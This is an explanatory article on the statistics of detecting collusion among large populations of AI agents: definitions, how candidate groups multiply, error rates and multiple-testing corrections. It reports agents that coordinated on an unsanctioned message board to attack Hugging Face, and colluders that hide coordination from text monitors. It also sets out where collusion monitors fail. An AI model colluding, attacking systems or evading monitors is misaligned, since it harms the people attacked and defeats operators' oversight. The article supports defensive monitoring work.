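# False alarms when searching many AI agents for colluding groups

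## What a collusion detector tests

A collusion detector is software that searches the records of many AI agents for signs that some of them are working together against the purpose their operator set. A false alarm occurs when it flags agents that were not colluding. A false alarm rate of one in a hundred may be tolerable if an investigator checks a single pair of agents chosen in advance. The same rate causes trouble when the software checks every pair in a large population, then every trio and every larger set, because each check is another chance for a false alarm.

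### Agents and collusion

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an autonomous entity that perceives an environment and acts in it to achieve goals. Most current agents are large language models with access to tools. Such an agent reads an instruction, runs a command or edits a file, and reads the result. It may also write to another agent, and it repeats this cycle until the task ends.

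The term collusion comes from cartels and rigged bids. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives its usual definition as a coordinated departure from the rules by several actors who gain at others' expense. Firms can collude explicitly, in secret meetings, or tacitly, by watching and matching one another's moves. For AI agents, Idowu and colleagues count any undesired cooperation as collusion, including the behavior in a 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues, where independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating explicitly.

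Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, define a group of two or more agents as colluding at a given moment if its members have all communicated with one another and every member then takes a harmful action. Communication can be through a go-between or consist of observing another agent's earlier actions. The platform's operator decides what is harmful. Rose and colleagues reject an earlier definition based on each agent's own gain because it is unclear whether language models have coherent preferences. They would have preferred to require that the messages cause the harmful actions, but testing this means re-running the agents without a message to see whether the action still occurs, so they settle for correlation.

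A candidate group is any set of two or more agents that a detector could accuse. Every member of a colluding group must take part in the collusion, so a conspiracy of five agents contains 26 colluding groups: ten pairs, ten trios, five foursomes and the full five. Four of the conspirators plus a bystander are not a colluding group, although that set would still help an investigator find the conspiracy. An honest group is a candidate group whose members are not colluding, even if they behave alike.

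Honest agents cooperate all the time. Two agents that split a job may exchange much the same messages as two that conspire, and Idowu and colleagues list distinguishing beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion as an open problem in the field.

### The size of the population

Until recently, someone monitoring AI agents could expect to watch only a handful at a time. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another shared an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They posted over 70,000 messages and files in five days. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands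 of agents in the same set of experiments. METR worked from about 1,300 very long transcripts, and its investigators had to give much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

Ordinary work has reached a similar scale. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect. It blocked about one decision in 47,000 that month, or over 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions the agents made. A separate system reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further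 automated review. Mint reports that about 50 of the most serious cases go to a human. These figures count single actions and transcripts, but a search for collusion has to deal with combinations of agents, which are far more numerous.

Suppose 1,200 agents run on one platform, and a single monitor receives all their records. Only the number comes from the Hugging Face case. More than half the agents on that message board took part in the attack, but whoever runs a routine monitor should expect most or all of the agents to be honest. In such a population, false alarms can far outnumber true ones.

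### What goes in and what comes out

The most obvious input is the agents' messages, which a second language model can read and rate for how conspiratorial they look. A detector can also use the agents' actions. Nakamura and colleagues give the agents a shared objective with a numerical value and measure how far a coalition's choices lower that value. If an ordinary run scores 100 points and the run with the coalition's choices scores 80, the shortfall is 20, and the coalition counts as colluding at any threshold up to 20. A clumsy team can also cause a shortfall, which is one reason to read the messages as well. But messages can mislead too. In the same experiments, some agents showed "collusion on paper", meaning they planned in text to collude and then often chose innocent actions.

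System logs add timing, such as two agents repeatedly pausing and resuming together. The last kind of input is the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally to produce its output. Rose and colleagues train a probe, a small classifier that reads those numbers and returns a suspicion score. A detector might need activations because colluders may leave no evidence in the text. In one environment that Rose and colleagues borrowed from other researchers, agents stated their coordination in words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

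A collusion detector outputs a score for one agent (such as how deceptive its activations look), a pair (such as how similar their bids are) or a larger group. Rose and colleagues give each agent its own probe, and the monitor combines the readings into one score for the whole population, a step engineers call sensor fusion. The monitor raises a flag if the score is above a threshold.

### One named group, or any group at all

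An investigator can use these scores to study two different questions. If a tip-off names agents 17 and 402, for example, the question is whether that group is colluding. Without a tip-off, the question is whether any group among the 1,200 is colluding, and if so, which.

The named-group question has a classical answer. Compare how probable the records are under each explanation:

likelihood ratio = P(records if 17 and 402 collude) / P(records if nobody colludes)

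and flag the pair if the ratio exceeds a threshold. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem from 1933, states that no other test with the same rate of false alarms catches collusion more often. The lemma requires that both probabilities are fully specified, which is a lot to ask with language models, but at least the target is clear. The investigator must also have named the pair before looking at the scores. Someone who picks out agents 17 and 402 because their score stood out has searched the population, and has to answer for the whole search.

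For the population question Rose and colleagues write the two hypotheses this way:

- H₀: no group colludes.
- H₁: at least one group, out of all possible groups of two or more agents, colludes.

H₁ is a composite hypothesis because it includes many explanations, one for each group that might be colluding. H₀ can be composite too, since honest agents may work alone, share a task or copy from a common source. A test has level α, say 5%, only if its chance of a false alarm is at most 5% under every form of honest behaviour that H₀ allows. A detector calibrated on agents with unrelated tasks may exceed that level when agents share a task.

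The two standard ways to extend the likelihood ratio to an unknown group are to compute it for every candidate group and keep the largest value, and to average it over the groups, weighting each by how likely it is to collude. The largest of very many scores is high even when every group is honest, so the first method needs a higher threshold. Averaging can hide a strong signal. Among 1,200 agents there are 719,400 pairs, and if one pair has a ratio of 1,000 while all the others are near 1, the equally weighted average rises by only about 0.0014. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every case, and they think it likely that none exists, because the best choice would depend on how many groups collude and how strong the signal is. For example, a method that suits one flagrant pair can miss forty agents that each look only slightly odd.

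Rejecting H₀ also doesn't identify the colluding agents. A monitor can have good evidence that some of the 1,200 agents are colluding without good evidence of which ones. Identifying the group is a separate task that can introduce its own errors.

### The error rates

Statisticians measure those errors in several ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose five of the 1,200 agents collude, and the monitor tests 1,000 pairs in one day. These include all ten pairs of colluders, and the other 990 pairs contain no colluder. The monitor flags 18 pairs, of which eight are colluding and ten are honest.

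A false positive is an honest group that the monitor flags. Agents 17 and 402 would be a false positive if they had written near-identical messages only because they were given the same bug to fix. The monitor produces ten false positives on this day.

The per-group false-positive rate is the chance that the monitor flags a given honest group. If the rate is 1% and the monitor tests agents 17 and 402 once a day, it will flag them about ten times in 1,000 days of honest work. The day's results are consistent with that rate, since 10 out of 990 is about 1%. But this figure is an average over all the pairs, and pairs that share a task may have a far higher rate than pairs with nothing in common.

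Power, or recall, is the chance that the monitor flags a colluding group. The monitor caught eight of ten colluding pairs, which suggests a power of 80%.

A p-value is the chance that an honest group would score at least as high as the group being tested. If agents 17 and 402 score 0.92, and honest pairs score 0.92 or higher three times in a thousand, the p-value is 0.003. A monitor that flags every pair with a p-value of 0.01 or less keeps its per-group false-positive rate at or below 1%, provided that its estimate of how honest pairs score is accurate. The chance that a flagged pair is innocent also depends on how many pairs are colluding, which the p-value does not measure, so the common reading of the p-value as that chance is wrong.

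Precision is the share of flagged groups that really collude. Here it was 8 out of 18, or 44%, so most of the detector's flags were wrong even though it had a 1% false-positive rate and 80% power. There were 99 honest pairs for every colluding one, so 1% of the honest pairs outnumbered 80% of the colluding pairs.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged groups that are honest. On this day the share was 10 out of 18, or 56%. If every flag on the next day were correct, that day's share would be 0%, and the average of the two daily shares would be 28%. The false discovery rate is the long-run average of these daily shares, where a day without any flags counts as zero by convention.

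The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false flag among all the groups tested. If false flags occur on one day in twenty, the rate is 5%, whether each of those days has one false flag or four hundred. The monitor in the example averages about ten false flags a day, so its family-wise error rate is close to 100% unless those errors are concentrated on a few days.

The monitor can test the whole population by rejecting the hypothesis "no group colludes" whenever it flags at least one group. If all 1,200 agents are honest, its chance of wrongly rejecting this hypothesis equals the family-wise error rate. If five agents collude, rejecting it is correct even when every pair the monitor flags is innocent, but those flags still count as errors in the family-wise error rate.

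The error rate an operator should control depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag shuts agents off automatically, even one false flag does damage, so the family-wise error rate is the natural choice. If flags only go to human reviewers, some false ones are acceptable and the false discovery rate fits better. But false flags still take up reviewers' limited time. If a team can read 50 cases a week, about the number that Anthropic passes to humans, and precision is 44%, about 28 of those cases will be honest pairs.

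## How the number of candidate groups grows

A monitor without a tip-off has to consider all 719,400 pairs among the 1,200 agents and every larger group as well. The last example had only 1,000 groups. The expected number of false alarms rises in proportion to the number of honest groups the monitor tests.

### Pairs, trios and larger groups

To count the pairs among N agents, list the N − 1 possible partners of each agent. The lists have N(N − 1) entries in total, and every pair appears twice, once on each member's list. The number of pairs is therefore

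N(N − 1)/2

A set of 1,200 agents contains 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 pairs. Doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The birthday problem uses the same count. *The rarity of DNA profiles* (Weir, 2007) explains that a group of 23 people has a better than even chance of including two with the same birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs and a match on any date counts.

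For groups of size k, pick the members one at a time. There are N choices for the first, N − 1 for the second, and so on down to N − k + 1 for the last. This procedure produces each group once for every order in which its members could come up, and k agents have k! = k × (k − 1) × … × 1 orders. Dividing by k! gives the number of groups, which mathematicians call "N choose k":

N choose k = N(N − 1)…(N − k + 1) / k!

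The number of trios among 1,200 agents is 1,200 × 1,199 × 1,198 / 6 = 287,280,400.

An operator rarely knows how many agents a conspiracy would have. The monitor in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), for example, scans subsets of agents without knowing the coalition's size. If every size is possible, each agent is either in the group or out of it, which makes 2^N possible sets. One of these is empty and N contain a single agent, so the number of candidate groups is

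2^N − N − 1

Five agents can form 32 − 5 − 1 = 26 groups of two or more, so a conspiracy of five contains 26 colluding groups. The table applies the formulas to four populations, the largest of which is about the size of Anthropic's internal platform in August 2026.

| Agents | Pairs | Trios | Groups of five | Groups of ten | All groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 252 | 1 | 1,013 |
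| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 75 million | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1,200 | 719,400 | 287 million | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10³⁶¹ |
| 30,000 | 450 million | 4.5 × 10¹² | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10³⁸ | 7.9 × 10⁹⁰³⁰ |

A computer that scored a million groups a second would take less than a second to score every pair among 1,200 agents, about eight months to score every group of five, and about 52 billion years to score every group of ten.

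Two bounds show where this growth comes from. Rao (2011), in *Review of Some Basics*, gives them as

(N/k)^k ≤ N choose k ≤ (eN/k)^k

where e is about 2.718. For the lower bound, write the count as a product of k fractions: N/k, then (N − 1)/(k − 1), and so on down to (N − k + 1)/1. Subtracting 1 from the top and bottom of a fraction greater than 1 makes it larger, so every fraction is at least N/k. *Computing the Shattering Coefficient of Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) has a short proof of the upper bound. Replacing every factor in the numerator by N shows that the count is at most N^k/k!. The number e^k equals the infinite sum 1 + k + k²/2! + k³/3! + …, and one of the terms in that sum is k^k/k!. It follows that 1/k! is less than (e/k)^k, which gives the bound.

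For groups of five among 1,200 agents, the bounds are 8.0 × 10¹¹ and 1.2 × 10¹⁴, and the exact count is 2.1 × 10¹³. For groups of k among N agents, the natural logarithm of the count is between k × ln(N/k) and k × (ln(N/k) + 1). Group size multiplies both expressions, while the population enters only through its logarithm. Adding a third member to the groups multiplies their number by about 399, a fourth by about 299 and a fifth by about 239, so each extra member adds two or three digits to the count. A larger population also multiplies the count by more when the groups are larger. Going from 1,200 agents to 30,000 multiplies the number of pairs by about 625 and the number of groups of five by nearly ten million.

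If an operator limits the size of group to search for, nearly all the groups within the limit have the largest size allowed. A lemma in *The Classical Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm Stabilizes in O(n) Rounds* (2026), a paper about an algorithm for comparing networks, bounds the total number of groups. N agents can form at most 2 × N^k/k! groups of up to k members, if k is at most half of N. Among 1,200 agents, groups of exactly five make up 99.6% of all groups of two to five, so including the smaller groups adds almost nothing to the count.

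### Several tests for each group

So far each group has had one test. A monitor may compare the wording of two agents' messages, the files they edit, the times at which they act and the bids they submit. If agents respond to each other with a delay, it also has to try several delays. Suppose it checks four behaviours at ten delays, from one minute to ten, and tests both whether agent 17 follows agent 402 and whether 402 follows 17. That makes

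4 behaviours × 10 delays × 2 directions = 80 tests per pair

or 57,552,000 tests for 719,400 pairs.

Assigning roles within larger groups multiplies the number of tests. In a rigged auction, one bidder may be chosen to win while the others bid badly on purpose. If the score depends on which bidder is the winner, each group of five needs five tests. If one of the other four also acts as a go-between, there are 5 × 4 = 20 ways to assign the two roles, and the 2.1 × 10¹³ groups of five need about 4.1 × 10¹⁴ tests.

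These extra tests matter when a high result on any one of them is enough to raise a flag. If each of the 80 tests has a 1% chance of flagging an honest pair and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one flags the pair is about 55%, since 1 − 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.55. The chance stays at 1% if the tests always agree, and reaches 80% if no two of them ever flag the same pair on the same occasion. Results at neighbouring delays usually resemble each other, so the real figure is likely to be below 55%, but an operator has to measure it. The operator could instead combine the 80 results into a single score by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking their average. Each pair then has only one test, although an average can miss a strong signal at a single delay. Repeating the search every day adds more tests.

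### The expected number of false alarms

If every honest group has the same per-group false-positive rate, then

expected false flags = number of honest groups × per-group false-positive rate

1,200 honest agents form 719,400 pairs, so a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would flag 7,194 of them on average. Each agent belongs to 1,199 pairs, so it would appear in about 12 flagged pairs on average. At the same rate, the monitor would flag about 2.9 million trios and 206 billion groups of five.

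The formula does not require the tests to be independent. Gordon, Glazko and colleagues (2007) prove this in one line in *Control of the mean number of false discoveries*. If each honest group counts as 1 when the monitor flags it and 0 when it does not, the number of false flags is the sum of these values. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the parts depend on one another, and the average for each group is its own false-positive rate. When the rates differ, the operator adds them instead of multiplying a single rate by the number of groups. This matters for pairs of agents because pairs overlap. If agent 17 has an unusual writing style that it shares with many other agents, all of its pairs may score high together.

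Dependence does affect how the false alarms are spread over time. If the tests on different pairs were independent, the daily number of false flags would have a standard deviation of about 84 and would fall between 7,000 and 7,400 on nearly every day. At the other extreme, a fault in a shared data source might make all 719,400 pairs look suspicious on one day in 100, with no false flags on the other 99. The average would still be 7,194 a day. Gordon and colleagues measured a milder form of this effect in simulated data on 1,255 genes, 125 of which really differed between two samples. When they gave every pair of genes a correlation of 0.4, the standard deviation of the number of genes their procedures flagged was about five times as large as with independent genes. A review team staffed for the average may therefore be idle for long periods and then receive far more cases than it can handle.

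The formula can also give a wrong answer if the rate is wrong, as a search of DNA records shows. In the 2000s, US police databases described a person's DNA at 13 standard places, called loci. In 2005 a court ordered the state of Arizona to report how many of its 65,493 profiles nearly matched one another. *Can simple population genetic models reconcile partial match frequencies* (Mueller, 2008) reports that 122 pairs matched at nine of the 13 loci, 20 at ten, one at 11 and one at 12.

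An essay quoted in Schneier (2008), *DNA Matching and the Birthday Paradox*, assumes a 7.5% chance of a match at each locus, so two random people match at nine chosen loci about once in 13 billion cases. The Arizona search could still find many matches because it differed from an ordinary search in two ways. It compared all the profiles with one another, which takes about 2 billion comparisons, whereas an investigator checking a crime-scene sample makes about 65,000, according to ABA Journal's *Are DNA Tests as Accurate as We Thought?*. It also counted matches at any nine of the 13 loci, and there are 715 ways to choose nine. The expected number of matches in the whole database is about 0.16 for one fixed set of nine loci and about 115 over all 715 sets, which is close to the number of nine-locus matches that Arizona found.

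Mueller tested this explanation more carefully by simulating databases of the same size with realistic gene frequencies. When nobody in the simulated population was related, he found an average of 100 nine-locus matches and 3.9 ten-locus matches. Arizona reported a similar number of nine-locus matches, 122, but about five times as many ten-locus matches, 20, and he rejected the simple model. Relatives and subgroups with shared ancestry make matches more likely, but even with both in the simulation, only a narrow range of assumptions fitted the data. According to ABA Journal, the matches at 11 and 12 loci were both between relatives. Multiplying by the number of pairs was correct, but the simple model's match rate was too low because it treated everyone as unrelated. A collusion monitor can repeat this error if its 1% rate comes from agents that have less in common than the ones it watches.

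### The share of flags that are correct

Now suppose that five of the 1,200 agents collude, which makes ten colluding pairs and leaves 719,390 honest ones. The monitor tests every pair with 90% power and a 1% per-group false-positive rate:

- true flags: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- false flags: 719,390 × 0.01 ≈ 7,194
- precision: 9 / (9 + 7,194) ≈ 0.12%

About one flag in 800 is correct. In the earlier example, the monitor had the same false-positive rate and slightly lower power, but its precision was 44% because it tested only 990 honest pairs. A team that reads 50 cases a week would need almost three years to read the flags from one search of all the pairs. If it read them in random order, it would come across a colluding pair about once every 16 weeks. Higher power would hardly help, because precision would rise only to 0.14% even if the monitor caught all ten colluding pairs.

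If the false-positive rate falls to one in a million and power stays at 90%, the monitor raises 9 true flags and 0.72 false ones on average, so its precision is about 93%.

A monitor usually lowers its false-positive rate by raising its threshold, which also makes it miss more colluding pairs. Suppose the scores of honest pairs follow a bell curve, and those of colluding pairs follow one with the same spread but a higher average. A z-score is the number of standard deviations a score lies above the honest average. A 1% false-positive rate puts the threshold at a z-score of 2.33, and if the monitor catches 90% of colluding pairs at that threshold, their average z-score is 3.61. A false-positive rate of one in a million raises the threshold to 4.75. Only about 13% of colluding pairs score that high, so the monitor produces an average of 1.3 true flags and 0.7 false ones. Its precision is about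 64%, but it misses nearly nine in ten colluding pairs.

The monitor would keep 90% power at the stricter threshold only if colluding pairs had an average z-score of about 6.0. It might reach this by collecting more records before it decides. If its score averages many independent observations, a colluding pair's z-score grows with the square root of the number of observations, so the monitor needs about 2.8 times as many. That could mean waiting almost three times as long while the agents continue to collude. The monitor may need even more observations than this, because successive actions by the same agent are rarely independent.

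A false alarm rate that is low enough for pairs can still be far too high for larger groups. At a rate of one in a million, the monitor would flag about 287 honest trios and 21 million honest groups of five. The five conspirators form only ten trios and one group of five.

### The hotel example and Bonferroni's principle

In their textbook *Mining of Massive Datasets*, Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman explain the problem with an example about terrorism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government started Total Information Awareness, a program meant to search credit-card receipts, hotel records and travel data for signs of terrorist activity. Congress eventually ended it after objections about privacy. Leskovec and colleagues set privacy aside and ask whether such a search could find terrorists at all.

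In a hypothetical example, plotters meet at hotels from time to time, and investigators have 1,000 days of hotel records covering a billion people. Each person spends one day in 100 at a hotel. There are 100,000 hotels with room for 100 guests each, just enough for the ten million people who stay at one on any given day. The investigators suspect any two people who were at the same hotel on two different days, even if they shared a different hotel each time.

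Now suppose that there are no plotters, and that everyone chooses days and hotels at random. The expected number of suspicious pairs follows in a few steps:

- The chance that two given people both go to a hotel on a given day is 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴.
- The chance that they choose the same one out of 10⁵ hotels is 10⁻⁴ / 10⁵ = 10⁻⁹.
- The chance that this happens on two given days is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹⁸.
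- A billion people form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, and 1,000 days form about 5 × 10⁵ pairs of days.
- The expected number of suspicious coincidences is 5 × 10¹⁷ × 5 × 10⁵ × 10⁻¹⁸ = 250,000.

Any given pair of people has only about a one in two trillion chance of coming under suspicion, yet the search produces 250,000 false pairs. Each pair of days gives two innocent people another chance to match, just as each delay does for two innocent agents in the collusion monitor.

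If ten pairs of real plotters are also in the data, the police have to investigate about 250,000 innocent pairs to find them. Even if the search catches all ten, only about one flagged pair in 25,000 is real. Leskovec and colleagues conclude that the amount of work and the intrusion on half a million innocent people probably make the method unworkable. This estimate assumes that people choose hotels at random, but couples and coworkers often travel together, so a real search would flag many more innocent pairs.

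Leskovec and colleagues leave some variations of the hotel example as exercises. Doubling the records to 2,000 days makes about four times as many pairs of days, which raises the expected number of false pairs from 250,000 to a million. Doubling both the people and the hotels leaves the expected number unchanged. There are four times as many pairs of people, but two guests are half as likely to choose the same hotel on each day, and therefore a quarter as likely to do so on both days. Requiring a third shared day reduces the expected number of false pairs from 250,000 to about 0.08, but the search can then find only plotters who met at least three times.

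Leskovec and colleagues draw a general rule from this, called Bonferroni's principle, which is an informal version of a statistical correction for testing many hypotheses. Before searching, an investigator calculates how many events of the suspicious kind would occur if the data were random. If that number is much larger than the number of real cases they hope to find, almost everything they find is likely to be false.

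The principle works without an estimate of power because a search cannot find more real cases than exist. With ten colluding pairs and 7,194 expected false flags, precision can be at most about 10 / 7,204, or 0.14%, however good the detector is at recognising collusion. But a small expected number of false flags does not indicate how much collusion the monitor will catch, because a monitor that never flags anyone also has no false alarms.

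## How small the error rate per group must be

At a 1% false-positive rate, a search of all 719,400 pairs among 1,200 agents produces far more false flags than the few correct ones, so the rate must be lower. How much lower depends on which overall error the operator wants to limit and on how the scores of different groups are statistically dependent. The standard corrections all start from a p-value for each candidate group, and none of them can fix inaccurate p-values.

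### Limiting the chance of any false flag

The Bonferroni correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below a chosen level α. If the monitor tests m groups, it flags only those with a p-value of α/m or less. For a 5% family-wise rate over all pairs, the threshold is

0.05 / 719,400 ≈ 7.0 × 10⁻⁸

or about one in 14 million.

The proof uses the union bound (Boole's inequality), by which the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. There are at most m honest groups, and the monitor flags each with a chance of at most α/m, so the chance of any false flag is at most m × α/m = α. This holds no matter how the scores depend on one another. The sum counts a case with several false flags once for each flag, so the correction is stricter than necessary when candidate groups overlap and their scores rise together.

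If the tests are independent, the exact chance can replace the bound. With a per-group rate a, the chance of no false flag among m honest groups is (1 − a)^m. Setting this equal to 1 − α gives the Šidák correction:

a = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m)

The Šidák correction allows an error rate of 7.13 × 10⁻⁸ per pair instead of 6.95 × 10⁻⁸, which lowers the required z-score by about 0.005. This gain is hardly worth assuming that the tests are independent, and pairs that share an agent are not. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) warns that the Šidák guarantee can fail when test results are negatively dependent, meaning that a high score for one group makes high scores for others less likely.

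*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) improved on Bonferroni without adding assumptions. The monitor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

To see why this is safe, let m₀ be the number of honest groups. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − α, every honest group has a p-value above α/m₀. When this happens, only colluding groups come before the first honest group in the list. There are at most m − m₀ of them, so the first honest group's threshold is at most α/m₀. Its p-value is higher than that, so the procedure stops before it flags any honest group.

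Holm's method flags everything that Bonferroni flags and sometimes more. Holm gives an example with ten independent tests, in which the average z-score is 0 for four tests, 3 for two and 6 for four. Bonferroni has a 44% chance of detecting both of the weaker effects, and Holm's method has a 57% chance. But six of the ten tests in this example had a real effect. A monitor that has flagged ten pairs out of 719,400 compares the next p-value with 0.05 / 719,390, which is almost the same threshold as before.

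### How much evidence the threshold requires

An error rate as small as one in 14 million makes the threshold seem harder to meet than it is. The table converts error rates into z-scores for 1,200 agents and a 5% family-wise rate, assuming that honest scores follow a bell curve and that only high scores are suspicious. The last column shows how many independent observations the monitor needs to catch a colluding group 90% of the time, compared with a test of one named group. This comparison assumes that each observation carries equally strong evidence whatever the size of the group.

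| What the monitor searches | Number of groups | Per-group rate | z-score needed | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One named group | 1 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 1 |
| All pairs | 719,400 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.3 | 5 times |
| All trios | 287 million | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.3 | 7 times |
| All groups of five | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 7.8 | 10 times |
| All groups of ten | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻²⁶ | 10.5 | 16 times |
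| All groups of two or more | 1.7 × 10³⁶¹ | 2.9 × 10⁻³⁶³ | 40.7 | 206 times |

Among 1,200 agents, there are about 29 million times as many groups of five as pairs, yet the required z-score rises only from 5.3 to 7.8. Increasing the population to 30,000 agents has an even smaller effect, raising the z-score needed for a search of all pairs from 5.3 to 6.3.

The reason is the shape of the bell curve, which falls off faster the further out one goes. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 standard deviations makes a false flag about 7 times rarer, while raising it from 5 to 6 makes it about 290 times rarer. For any positive z, the chance that an honest score exceeds z is at most ½e^(−z²/2). Setting this bound equal to α/m and solving for z gives

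z = √(2 ln(m / 2α))

This z-score is always sufficient but slightly higher than necessary: for pairs it is 5.6, while the exact value is 5.3. When m is large, the formula grows like √(2 ln m), which is also roughly the highest score to expect among m independent honest groups. At a 5% family-wise rate, √(2 ln m) happens to be within 0.1 of the exact threshold for every search in the table. Multiplying the number of groups only adds to ln m, and the square root reduces the effect further. Since a colluding group's z-score grows with the square root of the number of observations, the number of observations needed grows roughly in proportion to ln m.

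This calculation depends on knowing how often honest groups get very high scores. Suppose honest scores follow Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which looks much like a bell curve but has somewhat heavier tails. An operator who assumes a bell curve would hardly notice the difference when testing one named group at 5%, because the true false alarm rate would be 4.8%. But an honest pair would pass the 5.3 threshold about 1,100 times as often as intended, and a search of all pairs would produce an average of 55 false flags instead of 0.05.

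The operator also cannot easily check such a rate by counting false flags. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 7.0 × 10⁻⁸, a monitor would have to test about 43 million independent honest pairs without a false flag. For groups of five, it would have to run about 10¹⁵ tests. The operator therefore has to extrapolate from less extreme scores, and the small z-scores in the table are only as reliable as that extrapolation.

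### Dividing the budget among group sizes

An operator who does not know how many agents are colluding might search all groups of two to five agents. A single Bonferroni threshold for that search would be 0.05 divided by the number of groups, about 2.1 × 10¹³, which requires a z-score of 7.8. Nearly all the groups have five members, but the same threshold would apply to pairs.

The operator can instead divide the 5% among the group sizes first. If there are K sizes, each group of size k gets the threshold

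α / (K × (N choose k))

For each group size, the number of groups times this threshold is α/K. These products add up to α across the K sizes, so the union bound still applies. With four sizes, the required z-scores are 5.5 for pairs, 6.5 for trios, 7.3 for foursomes and 8.0 for groups of five. A colluding pair with an average z-score of 6.5 would be flagged 84% of the time, compared with 9% under the single threshold. In exchange, the required z-score for groups of five rises by less than 0.2.

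Dividing the budget among group sizes helps most when the operator sets no limit on size. Even if each of the 1,199 possible sizes gets an equal share, pairs need a z-score of only 6.4, compared with 40.7 under a single threshold.

Webb (2008), in *Layered Critical Values*, found that such thresholds let software that searches databases for patterns make more discoveries while still strictly controlling false ones. The shares can be unequal, as long as they are fixed before anyone looks at the scores. An operator who expects small conspiracies, for example, could reserve half the error budget for pairs.

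This can lead a monitor to overlook its strongest evidence. With four equal shares, it flags a pair with a p-value of 10⁻⁸ but not a group of five with a p-value of 10⁻¹⁵. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* recommends favoring simple patterns only when that suits the problem. It often suits a collusion search, because a group of five colluders contains ten pairs that may reveal the collusion, but it is a poor choice if the evidence appears only when all five are considered together.

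### Limiting the share of false flags

Family-wise control counts a search as a failure if it raises even one false flag among hundreds of correct ones. *An Efficient Rigorous Approach for Identifying Statistically Significant Frequent Itemsets* (Kirsch, Mitzenmacher and colleagues, 2010) shows how this can discard real findings. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 items and records a million purchases, with each item appearing in one purchase in 1,000. The probability that a given pair appears together in seven or more purchases by chance is about 0.0001. Chance alone should produce about 50 such pairs among the 499,500 possible, so if the shop finds 50, they are probably all coincidences. If it finds 300 such pairs, no two sharing an item, most are probably real, although the evidence for any one of them is no stronger than before. Bonferroni would not flag a pair with a p-value of 0.0001 in either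 case.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, turned this reasoning into a procedure. To keep the false discovery rate at or below q, the monitor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last place i on the list where

p-value in place i ≤ i × q / m

It flags that group and every group before it.

Benjamini and Hochberg tried their procedure on 15 comparisons from a trial of two treatments for heart attack. The four smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019 and 0.0095, and the fourth was for deaths in hospital. The Bonferroni threshold at 5% is 0.05 / 15 = 0.0033, so only the first three differences are significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for the fourth-smallest p-value is 4 × 0.05 / 15 = 0.013, so the difference in deaths is also significant under their procedure.

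Tan, Steinbach and colleagues (2018), in *Data Mining*, their teaching slides, suggest 10% or 20% as a normal false discovery rate. At 10%, the threshold for ten flagged pairs out of 719,400 is

10 × 0.10 / 719,400 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁶

which is a z-score of 4.7. If the tenth pair on the list meets this threshold and no later pair meets its own, the monitor flags ten pairs. It flags the ninth even if that pair narrowly missed the threshold for ninth place. The threshold makes intuitive sense, because a search of 719,400 honest pairs at this rate would produce one false flag on average, and one out of ten is 10%.

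For independent tests, a short proof gives the exact false discovery rate. With all p-values fixed except that of one honest pair, let r be the number of flags the monitor would raise if this pair's p-value were zero. The monitor flags the pair exactly when its p-value is at most rq/m, and it then raises r flags in total. This happens with probability rq/m, and the pair makes up 1/r of the flags, so it adds (rq/m) × (1/r) = q/m to the expected share of flags that are false. Summing over the m₀ honest pairs gives a false discovery rate of m₀q/m, which is at most q.

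The proof fails if the pair's p-value carries information about how many other pairs the monitor will flag. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, showed that the procedure still works under a form of positive dependence, which roughly means that a higher score for an honest group never makes high scores elsewhere less likely. Bell-curve scores satisfy this if no honest group's score is negatively correlated with any other score.

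A collusion score based on similar wording may well meet the condition, since an agent with a common style tends to raise the scores of every pair it belongs to. A score based on the share of an agent's messages that go to each partner does not, because if agent 17 sends a larger share to agent 402, a smaller share is left for its other partners.

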